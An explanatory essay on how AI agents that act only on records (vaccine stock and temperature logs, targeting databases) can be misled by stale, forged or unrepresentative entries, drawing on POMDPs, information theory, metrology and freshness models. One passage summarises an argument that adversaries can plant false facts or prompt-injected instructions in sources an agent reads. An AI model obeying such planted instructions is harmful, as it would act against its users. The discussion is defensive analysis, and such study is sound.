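# Overseeing AI agents that know the world only through records

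## How an agent acts on records instead of on what it senses

An AI agent is software that chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database query, a web form or an ordering system. In most current agents, a language model, a program that reads and generates text, chooses the actions. Many of these agents have no camera, thermometer or microphone. Instead of sensing the world, they read records, which are stored statements about it (readings, database entries, documents, images, messages). *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that simulates agents' surroundings, lists what agents typically observe: file and database contents, search results and, for agents that operate a phone or a computer, a structured text listing of what is on the screen.

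Acting on records often works well, just as a buyer can run a warehouse's purchasing from another city if the stock lists are right. But an agent that reasons correctly from a wrong entry can still do the wrong thing. Its overseer (the person, institution or monitoring system responsible for approving, checking or stopping its actions) may have no information beyond the same entry.

### A vaccine agent

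A hypothetical agent manages vaccine stock for a network of clinics. It reads a stock database and the temperature logs of the clinics' refrigerators. It can place an order, mark doses for disposal or message a clinic's staff, and a manager at head office oversees it. Such an agent is plausible, since Gibson (2026), in *AI is strengthening African health supply chains*, reported on an industry study that found AI already useful in this kind of work.

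The *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, states that vaccine refrigerators must stay between 2 °C and 8 °C. A single exposure to 0 °C or colder can destroy the potency of a refrigerated vaccine, and the vial may look normal afterwards. Staff who find an out-of-range temperature should label the doses, set them apart and keep them until the manufacturer or the health department advises what to do. If the agent trusts a log that wrongly shows safe temperatures, children can get injections that do not protect them. The agent can also throw away good vaccine if it trusts a log that wrongly shows unsafe temperatures.

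### From the refrigerator to the order

A chain of steps connects the vials to the agent's decision. A sensor or human observer detects the state of the world, and the observation is recorded as a written entry. That entry is stored, transformed, and later retrieved into the agent's context, and the agent then acts on it. Information can be lost or changed at every step.

An ordinary thermometer in a vaccine refrigerator measures the air, while a probe buffered in glycol or sand tracks the temperature of the vaccine more closely. A probe near the door or the cooling vent measures the temperature at that spot, which can differ from the vaccine's. Instruments also drift over the years, so CDC recommends testing their calibration every two to three years. A documented chain of such calibrations back to a reference standard, called metrological traceability, links the reading to the actual temperature.

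The temperature someone writes in a log can be wrong. For its report *Vaccines for Children Program* (2012), the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the US health department, visited 45 medical practices and left a calibrated logger beside each practice's own thermometer for two weeks. Every practice wrote down at least one temperature that differed from the logger's. Rounding and the loggers' tolerance of about 1 °F could explain small differences, but 24 of the 45 practices had at least one refrigerator entry that was off by 5 °F or more. One practice wrote 40 °F (about 4 °C, well within range) when the logger recorded 23 °F (−5 °C). The inspectors could not tell whether the thermometer or the person reading it was at fault, and an agent with only the log could not tell that there was a fault at all.

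Clerks and programs then store the entries and transform them by copying, totaling and converting them. *Assessing immunization data quality from routine reports in Mozambique* compared health facilities' reports for 2002 with the tally sheets behind them. On average, the reported number of vaccinations was 44% above the tally sheets for tuberculosis and 95% above for a combined diphtheria, tetanus, pertussis and hepatitis B vaccine. An agent that forecast demand from these reports would order far too much. The sample was small, with seven facilities in one district, and reports can be more accurate. In Guinea, *Evaluating the quality of routinely reported data on malaria commodity stocks* found a median difference of 4% between reported stock levels and those that survey teams verified on site.

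Retrieval further reduces the information that reaches the agent. If the agent queries the latest temperature of each refrigerator, it gets one number per refrigerator and not last night's minimum, which is also in the database. The results must then fit into the agent's context, the text the language model is given when it chooses what to do, and software often shortens or summarises material to make it fit. This can hide missing data. CDC tells staff who miss a reading to leave a blank in the log, but a program that reports the week's average temperature omits the blank without any notice, which removes the only sign that a reading was missed.

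Finally, the agent acts, and its action produces new records. A system can record "Order placed" even if the vaccine never arrives. *Claim Laundering* (2026) calls it a "record-state mismatch" when an agent's action log suggests an outcome that the latest observation does not support.

### States, observations and beliefs

The standard mathematics for acting without seeing is older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the partially observable Markov decision process, usually shortened to POMDP. It has these parts:

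- a set S of states of the world, of which exactly one holds at a time;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate benefit of taking action a in state s;
- a set Ω of observations;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

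The agent never gets to see s. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state, and revises it after each action and observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts the world's new state. The factor O weights each possible state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

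What an agent concludes from a normal log entry depends heavily on how often it expects to see one after something has gone wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent gives a 10% chance that a clinic's vaccines froze over the weekend, and Monday's refrigerator temperature entry is in range. Such an entry appears 99% of the time if nothing froze and 60% of the time if the vaccines did freeze, because the refrigerator has usually recovered by Monday. The chance that they froze is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.891), or about 6.3%. If the agent wrongly assumes that a freeze leaves an in-range entry only 5% of the time, it calculates a chance of about 0.6% from the same entry and sees no reason to ask anyone.

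The agent's conclusions therefore depend on O. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that their planner starts with a correct model, including O, but an agent reading clinic logs has no such model and cannot learn O from the logs alone. *Temperature integrity and exposure of vaccines to suboptimal temperatures* (Das, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reports readings from electronic loggers placed in 213 storage devices in three Indian states in 2014–15. The devices were between 2 °C and 8 °C only 60.8% of the time, yet the staff's logbooks for the same period showed a deviation for just 5.6% of devices. That few devices could not account for 39% of all storage time, so most of the deviations never reached the logbooks. An agent that relied on those logbooks to learn how often refrigerators fail would have concluded that failures were rare.

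The framework also treats gathering information as an action like any other. The robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' example can ask for directions, which takes time but provides information. Similarly, the vaccine agent can message a nurse to count the vials, which is worth doing when its belief is uncertain enough and the order is large enough.

Researchers now describe language-model agents in the same terms. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as a POMDP with a belief state that the agent updates at every turn. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses the interaction history, the whole sequence of past observations and actions, as the belief. A history contains everything needed to compute a belief, but it is not a set of probabilities, and experiments are needed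 to show whether a given model weighs the entries sensibly.

A more basic difficulty is that these papers put records into S. Abichandani and colleagues give "database contents and user preferences" as examples of true environment states. In *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, the hidden state is the contents of the database, and the score depends on the database's final state. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), defines the state of the world as the database states of the agent and the user. Under these definitions a database entry cannot be false about the world, because the entry is itself part of the world's state. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) does separate the record an agent reads from the world its actions produced, but this world also consists of database rows, committed values and files. Defining the state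 this way is reasonable for testing whether an agent uses its tools correctly. It would be a mistake for the vaccine agent, because there the state has to be the vials in the refrigerator, and the database belongs among the observations.

### What reasoning over a record cannot recover

Once the record counts as an observation, information theory puts a ceiling on what any agent can get out of it. Write X for the state of the world, Y for the record and Z for the agent's conclusion. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. Suppose that X, Y and Z form a chain, X to Y to Z, so that the conclusion depends on the world only by way of the record. The data-processing inequality then states that

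I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The inequality follows from splitting the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways: I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), where the bar means "given that one already knows". In a chain, Z adds nothing about X once Y is known, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Since I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

Many of the log forms in the inspectors' study had "≤3 °F" (about −16 °C) as their lowest freezer entry. On such a form, a freezer at −20 °C and one at −45 °C get the same mark. The difference matters for at least one current vaccine, mResvia, which CDC says must not fall below −40 °C in frozen storage. An agent that sees only the mark cannot tell the two freezers apart, however capable it is or however long it reasons.

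The inequality holds only if the record is the agent's sole link to the world, and usually it is not. If the agent also has other knowledge K about the case, the upper limit on its information about X rises to I(X;Y,K), which equals I(X;Y) + I(X;K|Y). K could include a news report of a weekend power cut in the clinic's town or a photograph of the freezer's display. General knowledge about how logs go wrong helps in a different way. It lets the agent extract more of the information already in Y, for instance by noticing that thirty identical readings in a row are unlikely. Lost information also does not always matter. Rounding to a whole degree is harmless when a refrigerator is at 5 °C but may hide a violation when it is at 1.6 °C.

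### Stale, forged and unrepresentative records

Three faults can mislead an agent even when every instrument works as it should.

A stale record was true when somebody wrote it but no longer is. Suppose the stock database lists forty usable doses, correctly counted in November, and the doses expired in December. The HHS Office of Inspector General found expired vaccine at 16 of the 45 practices in its study, on average 186 days past the expiration date. Records can become outdated even when nobody is careless. *Evaluation of Cold Chain Management Performance for Temperature-Sensitive Pharmaceuticals* quotes a hospital store manager in Ethiopia who had lost a colleague and was running the store alone. The manager said that checking and counting the products took up much of the effort and that updating the stock cards was "very challenging".

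A record is forged when someone makes or alters an entry to state something false, or manipulates the sensor so that it correctly measures the wrong thing. A coordinator who forgot Saturday's check and fills in "4 °C" on Monday has forged an entry, even if the motive was innocent. A person who moves the probe into a glass of cool water before an inspection has also forged one, although the thermometer measures the water correctly.

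Records can each be true and still mislead if they are unrepresentative. In Bangladesh in 2015, field teams found refrigerator logs with two readings a day at all 8 of the depots and 23 of the health facilities they visited. But *Cold-Chain Adaptability During Introduction of Inactivated Polio Vaccine in Bangladesh, 2015* reports that staff took readings on weekends and holidays at only 38% of the depots and 61% of the facilities. At the others, a refrigerator could fail after staff left for the weekend and recover before they returned, and the log would show no problem.

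Honest errors, such as a reading from a drifting thermometer or a miswritten number, fit none of the three descriptions, because the entry was false from the start and nobody meant it to be.

### Must there be an adversary?

The best-known recent argument about agents and their observations is almost entirely about forgery. Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, start from the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop that US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. Analysts of that loop assumed that pilots could trust their instruments. Physics constrained a radar return, so an enemy needed stealth or jamming to falsify it, whereas anyone can write false text. An agent that searches the web or reads incoming documents has to use sources that an adversary may control, because those sources hold the useful data. The adversary can plant false facts, or instructions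 that the model mistakes for its user's (prompt injection). Schneier and Raghavan argue that stopping models from making things up would not be enough, because an agent that interprets its inputs accurately can still be wholly corrupted. They add that AI must compress reality into forms that a model can read, and that attackers can tamper with those forms without changing the reality they represent.

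Much of this still holds without an adversary. The point about accurate interpretation applies unchanged to an expired dose that the database still lists as usable. Compression, as in the "≤3 °F" box, loses information whether or not anyone exploits the loss. The claim that a system can have only two of "fast, smart, secure" also partly holds, since checking entries takes time even if everyone is honest. This tradeoff matters less for the vaccine agent, whose orders take a week or two to arrive anyway, than for a system that acts in milliseconds.

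The remedies carry over less well. A digital signature can show who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but a stale entry can pass that test, and so can every entry in a log that is missing its weekend readings. Schneier and Raghavan want systems to verify context as well as content, which might include checking how old an entry is or what is missing around it, but they describe no check that would do this. The contrast between physics and text is also too sharp for records of physical things. Anyone can type "4 °C", but someone can also check that entry against the refrigerator it describes.

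### Would sensors of its own help?

Giving the agent its own sensors would shorten the chain but not eliminate it. The robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper has sensors, and it still sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. A digital thermometer converts a voltage into a number using a calibration that someone else performed, and that number measures temperature, not the potency the agent needs to assess. Gibson (2026), in *AI could make hospital inventory counting obsolete*, reported that the consultancy Gartner recommended hospitals prepare for supply rooms in which computer vision tracks the stock and triggers reorders. Such cameras could prevent much of the delay in updating stock counts, but they would not detect that a vaccine has been frozen if it looks like any other.

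A sensor gives an agent information with little delay and often lets it choose what to observe. The robot that is unsure of a junction can move closer and look again. An agent that reads a log is limited to the times, places and units that somebody else chose, perhaps months ago and for another purpose. If it can message the clinic, it regains some of that choice. The nurse's answer will also be a record, but it will be recent and about the refrigerator the agent asked about.

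## What ties a recorded measurement to the thing measured

A nurse reads 7.6 °C off a refrigerator's display and types it into the log. The entry means something only because other people had already defined the degree and checked the thermometer against a more accurate one. This groundwork belongs to metrology, the science of measurement, whose common rules come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), run by eight international organisations. The committee's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM) defines the terms, and its *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) explains how to calculate how far off a result may be. These rules help an agent only if the database stores more than the number, such as the unit and the thermometer's calibration.

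### From the reading back to the temperature

The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, and it has to be chosen carefully. "The temperature of the refrigerator" is a poor measurand because the top and bottom shelves differ in temperature and the phrase doesn't specify a shelf. In its introduction to the vocabulary's third edition, JCGM (2012) notes that every definition of a measurand has finite detail, so even the most refined measurement leaves a range of reasonable values. The committee calls this minimum uncertainty the definitional uncertainty. It is much smaller for "the temperature of the warmest vial at 9 a.m." than for "the temperature of the refrigerator."

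A general model of a reading is

z = g(q, s, e) + ε

Here z is the recorded value and q is the measurand. The instrument's state s includes how it was last calibrated and how far it has drifted since. The surroundings e include the position of the probe, and ε is random error that changes from one reading to the next. The function g describes how q, s, e and ε produce the number on the display. To estimate q from z, an agent needs some knowledge of g, s and e. This equation is the observation function O from the previous section, written for a thermometer.

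Calibration supplies part of that knowledge. A laboratory compares the thermometer's reading with a standard of known temperature, then uses the comparison to convert later readings into results with a stated uncertainty. In its 2023 draft of the vocabulary's fourth edition, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) warns against confusing calibration with adjustment. Calibration does not change the instrument. If a thermometer reads 0.3 °C high, the calibration certificate gives a correction of −0.3 °C, but the display still reads high. Someone has to apply the correction, and a database entry of "7.6" alone does not show whether anyone did.

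The laboratory's standard must also be calibrated against a better standard, and so on up to a reference such as a national institute's realisation of the kelvin. Under JCGM's *metrological traceability* entry, every link in this chain adds uncertainty, so the clinic's thermometer always has more uncertainty than the standards above it. Traceability is a property of the result, not of the instrument, so NIST, the US national metrology institute, leaves other organisations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results. A clinic that buys a thermometer with a certificate must also use it in the way assumed in the certificate for its readings to be traceable.

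### Adding up the uncertainty

Metrologists once divided errors into random and systematic ones and treated the two differently, and they had no agreed rule for combining them into a total. A recommendation of 1980 changed this. It told laboratories to express every component as a variance (a squared standard deviation), whether they had estimated it from repeated readings or from other information such as a certificate, and then to combine the variances by the ordinary rules of probability. The GUM builds on that recommendation. If the result is a function f of several inputs xᵢ with independent errors, then to a first approximation

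u² = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u(xᵢ)²

where u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of each input, expressed as a standard deviation. The derivative states how strongly the result responds to that input.

Suppose the nurse's 7.6 °C already includes the correction from the certificate, and three uncertainties remain. The calibration contributes 0.2 °C, drift since the calibration 0.3 °C, and the position of the sensor relative to the vaccine 0.2 °C. Each error simply adds to the reading, so every derivative has size one, and

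u = √(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = √0.17 ≈ 0.41 °C.

Laboratories usually report an expanded uncertainty U = ku. With k = 2, U is 0.82 °C. If the errors are normally distributed, the interval from 6.78 °C to 8.42 °C has about a 95% chance of containing the true temperature.

Summing the squares of the uncertainties assumes that the three errors are independent. If they always rose and fell together, their uncertainties would add directly, to 0.7 °C. Repeated readings can also mislead an agent that reads logs. A logger that stores a value every five minutes produces 288 entries a day, and averaging them shrinks the random error ε almost to nothing. But all 288 come from the same thermometer in the same spot with the same drift, so the average still has the 0.41 °C uncertainty. A naive calculation would divide that uncertainty by seventeen.

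Metrologists still disagree about what "uncertainty" should mean. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) describe a proposal to define it as the doubt that remains about a quantity after measuring it. About 900 people attended a webinar on the proposal in July 2025. Two thirds of the roughly 450 who voted supported it, but half of the respondents also wanted more justification before forming an opinion. The committee's vocabulary group kept the older, mathematical definition in the draft that went out for a vote in 2026. The older definition is also more convenient for an agent, which needs a number to use in its calculations.

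### Is 7.6 °C below 8 °C?

The vaccine limit is 8 °C, and 7.6 is less than 8. The interval around the reading extends past the limit, however, so the reading does not show that the refrigerator complied. The JCGM guide to such decisions, JCGM 106, also appears as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology. It gives the probability that the true value meets an upper limit T, for a normally distributed uncertainty, as

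p = Φ((T − y) / u)

where y is the best estimate and Φ the standard normal distribution function. Here (8 − 7.6)/0.41 is 0.97, and p is about 83%.

A decision rule sets in advance how to use such a result. Under *simple acceptance*, one accepts any reading within the limit, so accepting a reading exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being wrong. Under *guarded acceptance*, one first tightens the limit by a safety margin called the guard band. A common guard band is U, here 0.82 °C, which lowers the highest acceptable reading from 8 °C to 7.18 °C and keeps the chance that an accepted refrigerator was too warm to at most 2.3%.

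| Reading (°C) | Chance that the true value is 8 °C or less | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 99% | accept | accept |
| 7.6 | 83% | accept | do not accept |
| 8.0 | 50% | accept | do not accept |
| 8.4 | 17% | do not accept | do not accept |

A reading that fails to show compliance does not necessarily show a violation. An agent that threw away vaccine at every reading of 7.6 °C would destroy good doses about five times out of six. When a wrong rejection is the worse mistake, the margin should be on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a relative standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

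The overseer can decide whether to favour accepting or rejecting by comparing the cost of each mistake. Let a wrong acceptance cost A and a wrong rejection cost R. Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)A < pR, which at p = 83% means A is less than about five times R. Revaccinating children could easily cost more than five times the price of a few vials. JCGM 106 leaves the choice of limits to business or policy because it depends on consequences, so the vaccine agent's overseer should make that choice and write it down. The guide also mentions a third option, which is to measure again. The agent would then ask the nurse to set the doses apart and check with another thermometer, since a second reading from the same thermometer would repeat most of its error.

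### What the agent concludes from "7.6"

Suppose the database keeps only "7.6". The agent sees that this is below 8 and reports that the refrigerator complied. It has applied simple acceptance, though no one chose that rule. A more careful agent might guess the missing uncertainty, but its answer would then depend on the guess. If it assumes a standard uncertainty of 0.1 °C, the chance of compliance is above 99.99%. If it assumes 1 °C, the chance is 66%. The only clue in the entry is its decimal place, which is weak evidence because an inexpensive display can show tenths that its sensor cannot resolve.

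The 83% also depends on the agent knowing almost nothing about the refrigerator before the reading. Suppose the agent knows that this refrigerator usually sits around 5 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Combining that knowledge with the reading by Bayes' theorem lowers the best estimate to 7.2 °C and raises the chance of compliance to about 98%. This is legitimate if the prior knowledge is sound, but if it came from logbooks like the Indian ones in the previous section, which missed most deviations, the agent would be discounting a warning because of unreliable records.

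Some organisations deliberately leave measurement uncertainty out of their reports. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rule* (2022) sets out the testing company's default policy, which is to report "Pass" or "Fail" by simple acceptance, without the uncertainty, unless a standard or the customer requires otherwise. An agent reading such a report also lacks the measured value unless the report gives it separately. In the policy's defence, it follows an international guide under which laboratories keep uncertainty small by controlling their equipment, procedures and staff, and then treat it as negligible. Someone must still have judged that the uncertainty is small enough, however, and *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, includes an appendix on why simple acceptance criteria cannot by themselves define a valid decision rule.

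One way to make that judgement is OIML's capability index, which is the width of the permitted range divided by 4u. For a range of 2 °C to 8 °C and u = 0.41 °C, the index is 3.6, above the minimum of 3 in OIML's example from legal metrology. The clinic's thermometer is therefore good enough for most days. At 5 °C, the missing uncertainty doesn't affect whether the reading is within the range, so an agent could ask only about readings within about a degree of either limit.

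### Drift, calibration intervals and digital certificates

A calibration describes an instrument on the day of the test. Laboratories compare successive calibrations to estimate how far the instrument drifts afterward, then choose a time between calibrations that keeps the drift tolerable. Each calibration costs money and takes the instrument out of use.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the allowance for drift grows by 0.15 °C a year. Right after calibration, the combined standard uncertainty is 0.28 °C and the highest acceptable reading under guarded acceptance is 7.43 °C. Without recalibration, that limit falls to 7.18 °C after two years, as calculated above, and to 6.67 °C after four. A reading of 7.0 °C would pass at two years and fail at four, and the agent can tell these cases apart only if it can find the calibration date from the record.

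Drift can also harm a system that learns from its sensors. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) describes a simulated hydraulic-monitoring system in which sensors drifted while several sites trained a shared model. The model's recall, the share of real faults it caught, fell from 91.1% to 78.3%. Removing the influence of the bad data recovered much of the loss. In a clinic, the equivalent repair begins when a recalibration finds that a thermometer is far off. Every reading since the last good calibration is then doubtful, as is every order or disposal that relied on one. A database can list the affected readings only if it stores which instrument produced each value, not just a value such as "7.6".

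A digital calibration certificate could give software the missing information. It contains the same information as a paper certificate (the instrument's identity, the date, and the results with their units and uncertainties), but in labelled fields that a program can read without interpreting a scanned page. Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, has led the development of a common format in XML, a standard language for structured documents. An agent could look up the thermometer's certificate, apply the correction and calculate the guard band itself.

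The format alone is not enough, because programs at different organisations must also use terms such as "uncertainty" and "reference" in the same sense. That work was still under way in 2026. According to JCGM's minutes, organisations that had signed a joint statement on digital transformation planned a workshop for March 2026, and one of its draft aims was simply to survey the vocabularies they manage. JCGM also plans to publish the new VIM in a machine-readable form. The clinic's temperature log needs a field for the thermometer's serial number, because without one the agent cannot use even a perfect certificate.

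### Proposals to extend traceability to AI

Several recent authors propose applying these ideas to AI systems. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) treats a clinical AI as an instrument that "measures" the patient's state. It proposes layers of fixed rules, language models and human reviewers, with metrics based on uncertainty, calibration and traceability. The system would gain authority in stages, from raising alerts to limited direct action, as evidence of its reliability accumulates. The paper offers a framework, and its abstract reports no trial results.

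Zabolotnii and colleagues also draw a mistaken parallel between metrological traceability and the ability to see which data and mechanisms produced a recommendation. The VIM separates the two, noting that people also use "traceability" for the history of a document or a sample. Knowing that a recommendation came from Tuesday's blood test is useful, but it does not calibrate the system. A chain of calibrations would require comparing the system's outputs with cases whose answers were established by better methods, and stating the error at each step.

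The idea applies more naturally in laboratories, because an AI system there may run the instruments itself. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, surveys machines that form hypotheses and test them with laboratory robots, and asks for complete provenance in their development. King also remarks that nature is honest, in that experiments can be noisy but the physical world does not set out to deceive. Metrology makes much the same assumption. A calibration certificate covers wear and drift but offers little protection against a person who moves the probe. King's article does not test whether traceable inputs improve an AI scientist's conclusions.

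*2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) names noisy, incomplete and inconsistent data as one of the most critical challenges for factories and lists "data-centric metrology" among the emerging approaches. A roadmap like this sets research directions but does not test them.

Gopinath and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of AI in machines, vehicles and connected devices. Some of these studies score data quality to decide whether a system should use a record. In one experiment with artificially added noise, the score fell as the model's prediction error rose, with a correlation of −0.95. The reviewers caution that the researchers had built the score from the same quality measures, so the result shows only that it tracked errors in that experiment. Researchers in a second study had not validated their scoring formula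 from end to end, and those in a third had not calibrated their thresholds against data. None of the 27 studies followed data through the whole life of a system. The evidence that bad measurements degrade AI decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular score would catch them.

Metrologists are at an early stage here too. The JCGM group responsible for the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025 to find out how it could contribute, and concluded that the two fields first need a shared terminology.

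### A traceable number for the wrong quantity

Even a complete chain of calibrations does not ensure that the uncertainty is adequate for a given purpose or that nobody made a mistake, as JCGM says in a note to its definition of traceability. The practice that logged 40 °F when the inspectors' device recorded 23 °F could have misread a properly calibrated thermometer.

A subtler failure can occur even when the reading is correct. The air temperatures in the log may be exactly right, and traceable to the kelvin through four documented calibrations, even though the vials against the back wall froze. The uncertainty on the certificate describes how well the thermometer measures temperature, so it does not cover the difference in temperature between the sensor and the vials. The 0.2 °C allowance for sensor position covers part of that difference, but only if somebody compared the two places.

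The draft vocabulary from BIPM distinguishes verification from validation. *Verification* is objective evidence that an item meets specified requirements. *Validation* is verification where those requirements are adequate for the intended use. A thermometer accurate to 0.2 °C can pass verification while the clinic's monitoring fails validation, because one air temperature a day is an inadequate requirement for protecting vaccine. An agent cannot find this out from the log, however well documented it is, so a person who knows what the log is for has to ask whether the requirements are adequate.

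### "This building is a barracks"

Many records that agents act on contain no quantity. A targeting database may list a building as a barracks, and an insurer's file may list a roof as tile. These entries have no unit and can't be given a numerical margin of error. Metrologists call building type and roof material nominal properties, which means their values can be compared only as same or different, not as more or less.

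The draft fourth edition of the VIM gives these properties their own chapter. It calls assigning a category an *examination* and defines counterparts to measurement terms, including examination standards, examination calibration and examination traceability. A laboratory that identifies a fish from its DNA, for example, can trace the answer to a database of sequences from identified species. The 2023 draft lists an optical system with a neural network that learns to recognise written characters as an example of examination calibration. But the committee has not decided to count classification as measurement, and after an inquiry among the member organisations it kept the existing definitions of measurement and metrology in ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the version that went to a vote. Notes in that version acknowledge the growing importance of examinations.

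An examination has a probability of being right instead of a spread of values. BIPM's 2023 draft defined "examination reliability" as the probability that the assigned category matches a reference value, and the 2026 draft replaces that entry with "examination uncertainty". In one of the 2023 examples, someone examines a cube five times and gets "cube" four times and "prism" once, for a reliability of 4/5. The calculation works because the example supplies the right answer. If five analysts label a building from the same old map, all five can agree and be wrong. The 2023 draft acknowledges that the metrological understanding of this reliability "is not well established", and that people often use words such as "weak" or "strong" evidence instead.

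Investigators could still build something like a calibration chain for barracks by visiting a sample of buildings, establishing what each one is, and counting how often the analysts or the software had labelled them correctly. The resulting error rates can differ greatly from the chance that a particular label is wrong. A classifier might label 95% of barracks correctly and wrongly label 5% of other buildings as barracks. Among 1,000 buildings of which 20 are barracks, it would flag 19 real ones and 49 others, so a "barracks" entry would be right only 28% of the time. JCGM 106 makes the same distinction for measurements, between the risk for an item picked at random from a process and the risk for a particular item that someone has just accepted. An agent about to act on one building needs the second figure, which a classifier's advertised accuracy does not provide.

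It is harder to establish what the label "barracks" refers to than what the name of a fish species or blood group refers to. Specialists maintain the classifications of fish and blood groups, and a sample stays in its category while the laboratory works on it. A building can house soldiers on one floor and families on another, and whether that makes it a barracks depends on a definition that the database may not include. The people who use the category have to settle that definition first, much as the clinic has to decide which vial's temperature it means, because more analysts or a better classifier cannot settle it for them.

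## Stale records: when the world changes and the entry does not

The label "barracks" goes stale when the soldiers move out and nobody updates the entry. Nothing in the entry shows that this has happened. But an agent that knows how old the entry is, and how fast such things usually change, can estimate the chance that it is out of date.

### The chance that an entry has changed

Suppose that changes to some fact come at random, at an average rate λ, and that a change is equally likely at any moment. Divide the time t since the last observation into n short intervals. The chance of no change in one interval is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals shrink. The chance of at least one change is therefore

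P(changed) = 1 − e^(−λt).

A stock count that changes every 10 days on average has a λ of 0.1 per day. After 3 days, the chance that it has changed is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 0.26. After 10 days, the chance is 0.63.

Slow changes add up too. Suppose, as an invented example, that a building changes its use once in fifty years on average. Among 1,000 ten-year-old entries, about 180 (18%) would describe a building that has since changed its use, even though an agent might reasonably treat such entries as permanent.

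The formula is less accurate when changes follow a schedule or can be reversed. If deliveries always arrive on Tuesdays, a count from Monday evening goes out of date much faster than one from Tuesday evening. If a fact has only two possible values and switches back and forth between them at rate λ, the chance that the entry is wrong is (1 − e^(−2λt))/2. This gives 0.23 instead of 0.26 in the stock example and never exceeds one half.

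A more serious problem is estimating λ, the rate at which the recorded things change. An agent could count how often an entry changed in the past, but a neglected entry and a stable one look the same in the database, since neither shows any changes. To tell them apart, someone has to check a sample of the things the entries describe.

### How old is the information?

Engineers who design sensor networks use a measure called the age of information, which is the time that has passed since the observation behind the newest entry available. Suppose a clinic counts its vaccine every T days and each count takes D days to reach the database. The age is D when a count arrives. It then grows by a day every day and reaches D + T just before the next count arrives, so the average age is

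D + T/2.

With weekly counts and a two-day delay, the latest recorded count is 5.5 days old on average and 9 days old at most. Counting daily would cut the average to 2.5 days if the delay stayed the same. But if the extra forms give the clerk a backlog and the delay grows to six days, the average rises to 6.5 days, which is worse than with weekly counts.

Age takes no account of whether anything happened. A nine-day-old count is still correct if nobody has opened the refrigerator. Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina, computer scientists who studied how search engines should keep their copies of web pages current, used a measure that does take account of it. Their *freshness* is the share of the time during which a stored copy matches the original. For an entry that somebody refreshes f times a day at regular intervals, it is

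F = (f/λ)(1 − e^(−λ/f)).

Freshness is the average of e^(−λt), the chance of no change since the last refresh, over the interval between two refreshes. The weekly stock count has a freshness of 0.72 if it reaches the database immediately. A delay of D multiplies freshness by e^(−λD), so the two-day delay lowers it to 0.59, and the entry is out of date about 41% of the time.

### Refreshing the fastest entries can waste effort

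The formula shows why it can be a mistake to check most often the records that change most often. Suppose a busy clinic's stock count changes ten times a day, a quiet clinic's changes once every two days, and the agent can request only one recount a day between the two clinics.

| How the agent divides its recounts | Busy clinic's freshness | Quiet clinic's freshness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
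| All to the busy clinic | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| In proportion to the rate of change | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Equally | 5% | 63% | 34% |
| All to the quiet clinic | 0% | 79% | 39% |

A recount stays correct for an average of 2.4 hours at the busy clinic and two days at the quiet one. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that dividing checks equally among entries keeps average freshness at least as high as dividing them in proportion to the entries' rates of change. The division that maximizes average freshness can leave the fastest-changing entries unchecked, as it does here.

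Not checking the busy clinic's entry makes sense only if the agent also stops relying on it, for instance by messaging the nurse just before each order. The freshness measure also gives the same weight to a count that is off by one vial and a record that mistakes a school for a barracks, so a budget for checks has to account for the harm an error could do as well.

### When somebody wrote the entry, and when somebody looked

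In all these formulas, time runs from the last observation of the fact. Databases usually store the time when somebody last wrote the entry, which can differ greatly. Suppose staff counted forty doses on 1 November, and on 1 December a technician moved the database to a new system that stamped every entry with that day's date. On 4 December, an agent that trusts the stamp puts the chance that the count has changed at 26%, but the count is 33 days old and the chance is 96%.

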